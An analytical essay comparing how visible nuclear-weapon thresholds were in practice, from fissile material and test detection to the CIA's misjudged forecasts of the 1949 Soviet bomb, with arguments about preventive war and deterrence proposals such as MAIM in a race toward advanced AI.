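# How Clear Nuclear Thresholds Were in Practice, and What That Implies for AI

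## The stages of a nuclear weapons program and how outsiders detect them

A nuclear threshold is the point at which a state counts as nuclear-armed. By the usual count, ten states have crossed it since 1945: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Other governments had strong reasons to want to know when each state crossed the threshold. Even a small nuclear arsenal makes a state far more dangerous to attack, so a rival that intends to use force to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons has to act before it has them. Strategists call this a preventive attack, meaning one intended to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that a government believes is imminent.

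Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this subject. Some writers worry that a state might attack a rival to stop it from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others think such a war unlikely, partly because AI has no visible threshold comparable to a nuclear test. That argument depends on nuclear thresholds having been visible. A threshold's observability is how well, and how soon, outsiders can tell that a rival has crossed it, and the nuclear record provides a good deal of evidence about this. Outsiders have made both false positives, judging that a capability or event existed when it did not, and false negatives, missing one that did exist.

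### From fissile material to an arsenal

A program starts with fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, so a state has to enrich it, now usually in centrifuges. To make plutonium, a state irradiates uranium in a reactor and then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*).

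The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its Safeguards Glossary (2022 edition) sets a "significant quantity" at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. This is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing and is different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

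Experts disagree about the threshold even at this stage, the most measurable of a program. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common reading of the IAEA's figure as the minimum for one bomb, and points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which would strain an agency that is chronically short of money. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that both of the IAEA's significant quantities should fall by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to a kilogram.

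The next stage is building the device. In a gun-type bomb, a charge fires one piece of uranium into another. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a core, often of plutonium, from all sides at once, which is much harder to get right. The IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components, one to three weeks if it started from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates don't cover the full time needed to make a bomb, because they leave out transport and final assembly and assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts.

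A state may then test the device to learn whether it works and to measure its yield, the energy of the explosion, given in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. After that, engineers must turn a device that can explode in a shaft into a weapon small and rugged enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. To field an arsenal, the state must also build a number of weapons, store them safely, train crews and decide who can order their use.

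Not every program has gone through the stages in this order. The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and Israel appears to have fielded an arsenal without any test.

### Where law and scholarship place the threshold

The best-known legal definition puts the threshold at the test. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) defines a nuclear-weapon State in Article IX as one that "has manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, and the date rules out any others. Article II sets an earlier threshold for all other parties, which promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire a nuclear explosive, so one of them can break the treaty by building a device that it never sets off.

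India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea fall outside the definition no matter how many weapons they build. In *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, Mishra (2020) examines what would count as recognizing such a state and asks whether President Trump's willingness to meet North Korea's leader Kim Jong-un in 2018 already amounted to recognition.

The fullest scholarly treatment, the political scientist Jacques Hymans's *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010), describes a slow shift in the threshold from a nuclear test to a significant quantity of nuclear material. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter and two co-authors had argued for the material threshold in 1979. They reasoned that a government that could assemble a bomb within days or hours could make the same threats as a nuclear power, so for practical purposes it had the bomb. Mohamed ElBaradei, as head of the IAEA,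 likewise called states with enough material "virtual" nuclear weapon states.

Hymans wants to keep the test as the marker. An explosion is a public demonstration of power, which fits the idea that "going nuclear" is a revolutionary act. A blast of several kilotons also leaves little room for spin, and diplomats have already written this standard into the treaty. It is difficult to see whether a state has enough material for a bomb, so claims about it are easy to exaggerate, and a state that does have enough may still be years from a weapon. Hymans also worries that if the world began to treat Japan, say, as nuclear-armed because of its plutonium, Japanese leaders would no longer face a momentous choice about whether to become so.

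North Korea is the main example. In November 1993 a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question, gave a better than even chance that the country already had one or two weapons. North Korea had not tested a weapon, and the agencies based their estimate on plutonium they thought it had separated. By 2002 the CIA no longer gave odds and was telling Congress that North Korea had one weapon and possibly two. North Korea first tested a weapon in October 2006, with a yield of between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, the weakest first test by any country. In May 2008 it handed over about 18,000 pages of technical documents. According to press reports, these indicated that it had removed no plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor before 1992. Hymans concludes that the American estimate had been a false positive for well over a decade.

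The North Korean case is good evidence against equating fissile material with weapons. It is weaker evidence for using a nuclear test as the threshold, because Hymans infers from the 2006 test fizzle that North Korea was still a non-nuclear state, and its neighbors could not have safely planned on that. North Korea has since declared five more tests.

Hymans concedes that a nuclear test is an imperfect marker. In most cases it comes too early, since a test is not an arsenal. It can also come too late or never. Israel has had operational weapons probably since 1973, and perhaps since 1967, with no confirmed test. Hymans would keep the test as the default but put an asterisk beside any untested state that has enough material for a bomb and whose armed forces run the program. He reasons that soldiers favor surprise more than civilians do, and an untested arsenal preserves surprise. Of the ten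 nuclear programs, all four run by civilians tested before fielding weapons, compared with at least three of the six run by the military. Ten cases are weak evidence, and Hymans allows that several of them could be classified differently.

The choice of marker affects whether officials consider going to war. In Econlib's *One might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb* (2013), John Mueller, another political scientist, cites Hymans on how this happened. Twenty years earlier, officials in Washington would have found it preposterous to attack a country merely for getting better at enriching uranium. The idea became ordinary once they began to treat such a country as nearly nuclear-armed.

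### What the sensors record

Only the test sends a physical signal around the world, and governments have built several kinds of instrument to catch it.

Seismometers, which record ground motion, are the main tool for detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, producing strong compression waves. An earthquake comes from rock slipping sideways, which makes relatively more shear and surface waves. Analysts compare the two kinds of signal, and can roughly estimate yield from the size of the waves. Tests are hard to pick out because earthquakes and mining blasts are so common. The US National Research Council, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), counts more than 600 documented earthquakes a day and several million tons of mining explosives a year. The standard rule for screening out earthquakes nearly discarded the North Korean tests of 2006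 and 2009, and the treaty's monitoring body adopted a new rule in 2010.

Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A pump forces air through a filter, which staff replace daily, and a detector measures the radiation from the filter. A well-contained underground explosion releases no particles, but xenon, a gas that barely reacts with anything, can seep up through the rock and drift for thousands of kilometers. According to *Radionuclide monitoring*, from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), no other technology in the treaty network can show that an explosion was nuclear. Chemists can sometimes also date the explosion from the debris. The stations can't detect an explosion until the wind carries its particles or gases to them.

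Hydroacoustic sensors detect sound in the sea. Sound travels so far underwater that eleven stations are enough to cover all the oceans. According to the National Research Council, they could detect an underwater explosion of as little as one ton.

Infrasound stations record airborne sound too low for humans to hear, and are used mainly to detect explosions in the atmosphere. Volcanoes, meteors, storms and rocket launches also make infrasound. In the network's early years, its data center sometimes had to switch off the automatic system because it raised too many false alarms.

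Optical sensors on satellites can detect the characteristic double-peaked flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space. The United States has flown these sensors since the 1960s and now carries them on GPS and other satellites, but the treaty network has none. Much of the American data is classified, which limits how far the US government can use it to persuade others.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because, as of February 2026, it still lacked nine of the ratifications it needs. Its monitoring network operates anyway. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories were certified at the end of 2025. In July 2026 the organization announced, in *HA08 North repaired*, that hydroacoustic coverage was complete for the first time. By the CTBTO's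 count, the network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The organization supplies data and analysis, and member states judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

Hymans thought this network had made a secret test impossible. For explosions of a kiloton or so that looks right, at least underground. Smaller explosions are harder to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, with a seismic magnitude that a State Department official put at about 2.75, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied it, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The head of the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart. But the network can identify explosions only from about 500 tonnes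 of TNT upwards, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause. The Norwegian institute NORSAR put them at 3 to 15 tonnes. According to the JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), only one station, in Kazakhstan, had recorded them, and NORSAR could not rule out small earthquakes. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspect site, but it has not entered into force.

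China had tested many times before, so nobody's view of its nuclear status depended on the answer. A country checking whether its first bomb worked would learn little from a blast of a few tonnes.

### Four questions for a foreign government

A government watching a rival's program needs answers to four questions, and it is easy to take the answer to one for the answer to another:

1. Is the rival close to having a bomb?
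2. Has it tested one?
3. Does it have weapons?
4. Can it use them?

How close a country is to a bomb depends on its fissile material and its design work. Inspectors can measure declared material, and satellites can photograph a plant, but neither method reveals much about a hidden plant or a team of designers in an office. Hymans notes that analysts have to guess a great deal even when they know where all the facilities are. Being close to a bomb also doesn't show that a country intends to build one. Japan has long been close, judged by its plutonium, but has no weapons program.

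The National Research Council distinguishes detecting an event from locating it, identifying it as an explosion, and establishing that it was nuclear and who was responsible. A sensor can detect an event without showing that it was nuclear or who was responsible.

Governments can't answer the third question with a sensor network, because a finished weapon in a bunker gives off no signal that carries across a border. They depend on spies, intercepts, defectors and the rival's own statements. The answer to the third question can be yes even when the answer to the second is no, as with Israel.

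To use its weapons, a state needs aircraft or missiles, crews and a command system. Outsiders can watch a missile's flight test, but they can't easily tell whether a warhead fits on the missile. India's tests in May 1998 left no doubt that it could make nuclear explosives, but by Hymans's account it still needed at least a year of work before it could credibly claim a force able to retaliate.

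## The claim that nuclear thresholds were clear and AI thresholds are not, and the replies to it

Writers on AI and war often contrast AI with nuclear weapons. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), governments can verify nuclear activity and identify who is responsible for it, whereas companies develop AGI inside commercial clouds, where it would be extraordinarily difficult for outsiders to monitor. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, draws a similar contrast in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, noting that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures.

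Those who accept the contrast disagree about whether it makes war less likely or more. A government that can't tell when a rival is about to pull ahead has no obvious moment to attack. But it might attack early, for fear that the rival is closer to pulling ahead than it looks. Other writers think the contrast is overdrawn. In their view, AI development has a recognizable danger point too, and deterrence has never needed precise lines.

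### No obvious moment to attack

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls the contrast "threshold observability" and illustrates it with the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive debris within days and weeks of the explosion. The article argues that nothing comparable is likely to mark the first superintelligence. Neither side would have good enough intelligence to know when a rival's AI had begun to improve itself in a loop. People might also take time to agree that a superintelligence existed, especially if it did not resemble human intelligence. The article cites two occasions when Americans misjudged a rival's technology: the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the recent shock at how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek had built capable models.

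The article does not conclude that this makes a preventive war over AI less likely. On the related question of how AI might make the nuclear balance harder to judge, it says chronic uncertainty could fuel arms races and aggressive spying, or could weaken the incentive to strike first.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, does draw the reassuring conclusion in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through a very large number of small steps. He thinks some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for even a hugely intelligent AI to master quickly. Where AI does help, people will still need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can impose its will on the rest, so the others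 will never face a moment when they must act or lose everything. Mazarr also thinks intelligence on a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. As evidence, he says that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

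Mazarr also says that two things would undermine this view. A single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could force one side to contemplate strategic defeat. Even without such a threshold, leaders might be tempted to act if they believed that the advantage would come suddenly.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reaches a similar position from political psychology. Without concrete evidence of superintelligence, policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The paper allows that either country might still take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AIs were clearly going through an intelligence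 explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement. On this account, visible progress makes an attack more likely. The complacency that helps keep the peace may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control.

Two other RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also think preventive war unlikely, and it would be easy to count them as supporters of the missing-threshold argument. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. They kept that finding in the later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four key variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter, quotes in full:

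- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

An observable threshold isn't one of the four, though it could still affect them, since an attacker that doesn't know how far a rival has progressed will struggle to judge whether a strike would work. But Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. A leader can believe all of that without being able to see a threshold. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a later article by Burdette and three RAND colleagues, gives several reasons for optimism. According to RAND's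 summary, they are that leaders tend to manage crises, that nuclear weapons deter aggression, and that institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. The low estimate therefore rests mostly on reasons other than a missing threshold, and gives the missing-threshold argument little support.

A second finding from Burdette and Demelash does not fit that argument well. They think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state protecting its monopoly would already have AGI and would be watching for a rival to catch up. It would know from its own program roughly what to look for, so the lack of a public signal would probably restrain it less than it would restrain a state that had never built such a system. The United States was in a comparable position with the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949.

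### A long period of guessing

The political scientist Sarah Kreps accepts that AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons and thinks the danger comes from this difficulty. Her chapter, *Racing Toward Clarity* (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*), starts from Robert Jervis's 1978 account of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to make itself safer can make others feel less safe. When states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst and build up their own forces, and striking before the rival gets stronger can come to seem rational.

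Kreps argues that AI makes this worse. Nuclear systems could be seen and counted, whereas progress in AI is embedded in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Companies lead much of the work, and their plans may differ from their governments'. The most dangerous time is therefore the period before AGI arrives, when everyone expects something transformative but nobody knows how close anyone else is. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, adds that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities makes negotiating harder, because the two sides lack a shared estimate of their relative strength.

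Kreps's historical example complicates the contrast. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced deep uncertainty and crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Most of those years came after the aircraft filters had caught the Soviet test, so if she is right about the period, detecting the test did not remove the kind of uncertainty that she thinks leads to war. Her description of nuclear systems as countable fits the later Cold War better, when treaties limited missiles and there were ways of checking them.

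Kreps proposes moving through the ambiguous period quickly, and she suggests that AGI could then help governments forecast how a crisis might unfold. But she assumes moderate transparency during that period, with rivals able to see test results and the scale of training, which removes much of the opacity that she thinks makes AI dangerous. Miles Brundage, who wrote the next chapter, objects to the speed because he expects fierce competition to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. He also expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. On Brundage's timetable, the ambiguous period would be short but turbulent.

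The other well-known warning responds to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such bid. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that this could be highly unstable, "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because it would be so hard to know when a rival's program had reached the critical moment. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and would easily misread what it saw.

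Mazarr uses the missing threshold both to reassure and to warn, and the two claims are compatible because they assume different policies. The reassurance, in the 2026 essay, concerns what the United States and China are likely to do if neither has adopted a policy of attacking the other's AI projects. Without such a policy, the lack of a clear trigger is one more reason to do nothing. The warning concerns a world in which both have announced that they will attack at some point. They must then keep deciding whether that point has come, and the lack of a clear trigger can cause false alarms.

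The arguments also differ in what they mean by "no threshold", which Mazarr doesn't dwell on. It can mean that AI progress has no sudden turning point, or that it has one which outsiders can't see. Mazarr's reassurance depends mainly on the first meaning, since gradual progress gives a frightened government less to fear. The warning about MAIM and the Modern War Institute's argument depend on the second, since a state can only miss a critical moment if there is one. A hidden turning point also gives a frightened government a reason to suspect the worst.

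Mazarr doesn't rely on the absence of a clear threshold alone to keep the peace. He also wants formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI programs, better intelligence, continued investment, and above all enough resilience that no attack could succeed easily. His former co-author Karl Mueller has moved toward a similar position. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI development takes.

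### MAIM and its red line

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeated a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that no rival could trust a promise that it wouldn't. A rival would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait, by means ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They hope that if every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance.

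Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the objection that MAIM has no clear trigger by proposing one. They call it intelligence recursion, which means fully autonomous AI research and development, with AIs designing the next generation of AIs. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger, but recursion is an activity, and they consider it the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it proved faster.

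Another reply is that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people with imprecise words such as "reasonable". Governments can clarify a vague line through talks and an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses.

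The cyber example shows that a threat can work when its limits are vague, but it is less helpful on detection. If the power grid failed, everyone would know at once, and the only doubt would be whether the damage was bad enough to provoke retaliation. With recursion, a foreign government would first have to discover that it was happening inside a company's data centers, perhaps on the same machines that ran ordinary work the week before. Hendrycks and Khoja recognize this difficulty and want states to build verification measures, such as tracking the location of chips and inspecting data centers with the help of AI. But these measures would be an addition to deterrence, and they don't yet exist at the scale needed.

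Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could drive states to escalate early or by mistake, but reply that any race to superintelligence creates this problem, with or without MAIM. They argue that announced red lines and inspections would make it less severe than it would be in an unstructured race, where each government decides privately when to escalate. Rehman and his co-authors see the standing threat of sabotage itself as the added danger. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a world in which states would threaten sabotage anyway, while Mazarr compares it with one in which, so far, they don't seem inclined to.

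Most of this debate is about the United States and China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) project, because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and suggest that a state with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. Gradual progress would not reassure such a state much, since each step would leave it further behind.

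### Thresholds of use and of acquisition

The objection most directly relevant to the nuclear record comes from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also writing from IAPS. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. They list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear red line. A country could tolerate its enemy having nuclear weapons but would retaliate the moment the enemy launched them. They argue that AI has no equivalent. If the United States advances gradually toward superintelligence, China has to decide at what point the progress becomes intolerable, even though each further step looks too small to fight over. They call this a "salami slicing problem".

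This is a fair comparison with MAD, but the red line in MAD is a threshold of use, which a state crosses by launching a weapon. Early-warning sensors are built to detect a launch, though Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that a government could misread a signal. Preventive war concerns a threshold of acquisition, the point at which a state first has the weapon. We can infer almost nothing about how clear that threshold is from the clarity of the threshold of use.

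Wildeford and Delaney address this difference in a footnote. They write that for states the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as nuclear powers, the red line is building nuclear weapons, and that luckily this line is also "quite clear and visible". They give no evidence for this in the footnote, but it is the claim that matters for preventive war, and it is much more contestable than the claim about missiles in flight. American intelligence agencies believed for over a decade that North Korea probably had one or two nuclear weapons, and according to Hymans they were wrong.

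MAIM resembles the acquisition case much more closely than it resembles MAD. It calls for sabotage before a rival has superintelligence, and it involves no retaliation for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, saying that the parallel with MAD was meant for teaching and that the closer analogy is American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. They call such action preemption, but by the usual definitions it is prevention. They would answer that one state's sole control of superintelligence is an imminent threat to all the others. Either way, the lack of MAD's red line is not enough for critics to show that MAIM would fail.

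Distinguishing the two thresholds also shows that a nuclear test usually comes too late to help a preventive attacker, who has to act before the rival has the bomb. When aircraft filters detected the Soviet explosion, Washington learned that the American monopoly was over, too late for an attack meant to preserve it. The attacker needs warning of earlier stages, such as the enrichment plant or the design team. So if AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, it lacks an event that would mostly have shown attackers that their chance had passed. Mazarr makes a related point about AI, that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then stop the others from attacking.

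The writers who call nuclear thresholds visible are also describing different stages of a nuclear program. Beall refers to enrichment plants, which make fissile material. The Modern War Institute's example is debris from a test. Kreps says that AI lacks visible indicators such as missile counts and deployments, which describe an arsenal. Each may be right about one stage without showing that a rival could tell when a state had become nuclear-armed.

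### Where the disagreements lie

Five disagreements remain, and the nuclear record can help with most of them.

The contrast between nuclear and AI thresholds depends on nuclear tests being reliably detected, which one success cannot establish. American aircraft found debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, but that may have owed something to luck or to a recent decision to start looking. Detection also did not produce immediate agreement. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American nuclear monopoly had ended until others showed them further intelligence. The same article predicts a similarly slow and reluctant acceptance of superintelligence.

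If a state can build usable weapons without testing them, even a network that detected every explosion would miss some new nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney put the threshold at building weapons, which a seismometer can't detect. Anyone who thinks this threshold was still visible has to explain how outsiders could see that a state had crossed it.

A nuclear test may have shown only that a device worked, not how many weapons a state had or whether any could reach a rival's cities. If so, the nuclear age had some of the ambiguity that Kreps fears in AI, and her own dates suggest that it did.

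Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI developers might spread the work across many sites or conceal it, and that even open development may not show a rival how dangerous a system is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proposers acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja, in their later reply to critics, point to data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. What an observer should measure is also unclear. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, in defense of MAIM, says that the gap between two countries' AI matters more than the absolute level of either. A small nuclear arsenal, by contrast, is dangerous even when the rival has a much larger one. To measure a gap in AI, a government would have to keep assessing both its own systems and the rival's as they improved.

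**Does uncertainty restrain an attacker?** Mazarr thinks leaders won't start a war on poor evidence, but Kreps thinks that is how wars start. According to the abstract of a RAND paper, which an Argentine site reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, or might discourage leaders from running great risks while the danger is unclear. Mueller's chapter in the collection that includes Kreps and colleagues suggests why uncertainty could have either effect. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect, whatever the technology can really do. A leader who expects slow progress will probably see thin evidence as a reason to wait, while one who expects a sudden leap may see it as a sign that the rival is hiding something.

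## Was a first test bound to be detected? The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan, and kept the test secret. President Truman announced it less than four weeks later. This case supports the idea of a visible nuclear threshold better than any other. But American analysts had expected the first Soviet bomb to come years later, and the air patrols that detected the test had been flying routinely only since that spring.

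### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, says that the agency's projections of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 its Office of Reports and Estimates expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 the office's analysts doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953 and were almost certain they couldn't before 1951. Hillenkoetter (1948), *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the forecast that the CIA's director sent Truman that summer, put the earliest "remotely possible" date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The agency gave the same dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

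The office repeated the forecast even after the test. Burr (2009), who edits declassified documents at the National Security Archive, found that the office issued a paper on 20 September that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Air Force scientists had been studying the debris for more than two weeks by then, but the office was out of touch with scientific intelligence.

At a closed congressional hearing in October, Hillenkoetter argued that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly true of the earliest date the agency had given, but the error was almost four years when measured from the date it thought most likely.

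The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up the richest sources elsewhere. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946. The analysts had a strong clue that the surveys were wrong, because a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviets 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure helps to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The CIA calculated that it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore for a program that size, and kept the geologists' figures. They also thought that the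 Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project, though Burr estimates that it saved them a year or two.

By July 1949 the analysts had some firm evidence, but it led them to expect the wrong kind of reactor. A State Department cover note on that month's estimate reports "definite proof" that the Soviets had begun making heavy water on a large scale. A reactor that makes plutonium needs a material to slow its neutrons, such as heavy water or graphite. The analysts estimated that with heavy water alone, the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. They had not heard even a low-grade rumor about reactor-grade graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the plutonium in the August test came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk.

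The analysts knew of a chemical plant that seemed meant for extracting plutonium, which is why they considered mid-1950 a possible date at all. But anyone planning to stop the Soviet bomb by force would have needed to know about the reactor. The CIA concluded only after the test, in its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), that the reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

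### A detection system built in two years

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a financier who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the armed forces were doing to detect a foreign atomic test and learned that they were doing nothing. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Strauss told James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who refused to believe it until he had made some telephone calls. That September General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the job of detecting foreign tests to the Air Force.

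In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the American bomb, expressed "grave doubts" that the techniques to detect a distant nuclear test existed. Oppenheimer expected a high-altitude explosion to leave particles too few and too small to catch. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston company called Tracerlab, calculated that the hot debris would condense into larger grains. American tests at Eniwetok Atoll that spring proved him right. Aircraft caught fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, thousands of miles away, while the seismic and acoustic methods did poorly.

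Starting in April 1949, weather planes flew two missions a day from Fairbanks, Alaska, one to the North Pole and back and the other to Japan. Each carried paper filters in the airstream. The crews had to depressurize the plane every three hours to change the paper, and nobody had told them what the filters were for. The Navy used a much cheaper method. It collected rain from aluminum roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and chemists precipitated the radioactive particles out of the water.

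The Air Force's detection program was always short of money. In a 1966 article for the CIA's internal journal, Northrup, who had been the detection office's technical director, and Rock recall that the office's first request, for $30 million, was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. On 12 September 1949, while laboratories were analyzing the Soviet debris, a Defense Department review panel recommended cutting the program's budget to less than the office had already committed. Four days later, the office received an order to stop spending. It got the order reversed, helped by the evidence it then had of a Soviet test.

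Before September 1949 the system had raised 111 alerts. Burr attributes them all to natural events such as earthquakes, and volcanoes were also suspected. Northrup and Rock report that some of the B-29s also gave positive readings because they had picked up contamination at Eniwetok.

### Alert 112

On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska at 18,000 feet brought back a filter that gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert level of 50. The alert level had been 100 until 1 August, and that reading would not have raised an alarm then. But a second filter from the same flight gave 153, which would have exceeded the old level too.

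The news reached the Air Force's analysis center in Washington on the Saturday of the Labor Day weekend. The staff found it hard to believe. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing put the earliest possible Soviet test in 1951 and the most likely date in 1953, so a Soviet test seemed an unlikely explanation. They plotted how fast the radioactivity was fading, and over the next hours the rate looked more and more like that of fresh fission products. Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force flew 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which measured above 1,000 counts a minute.

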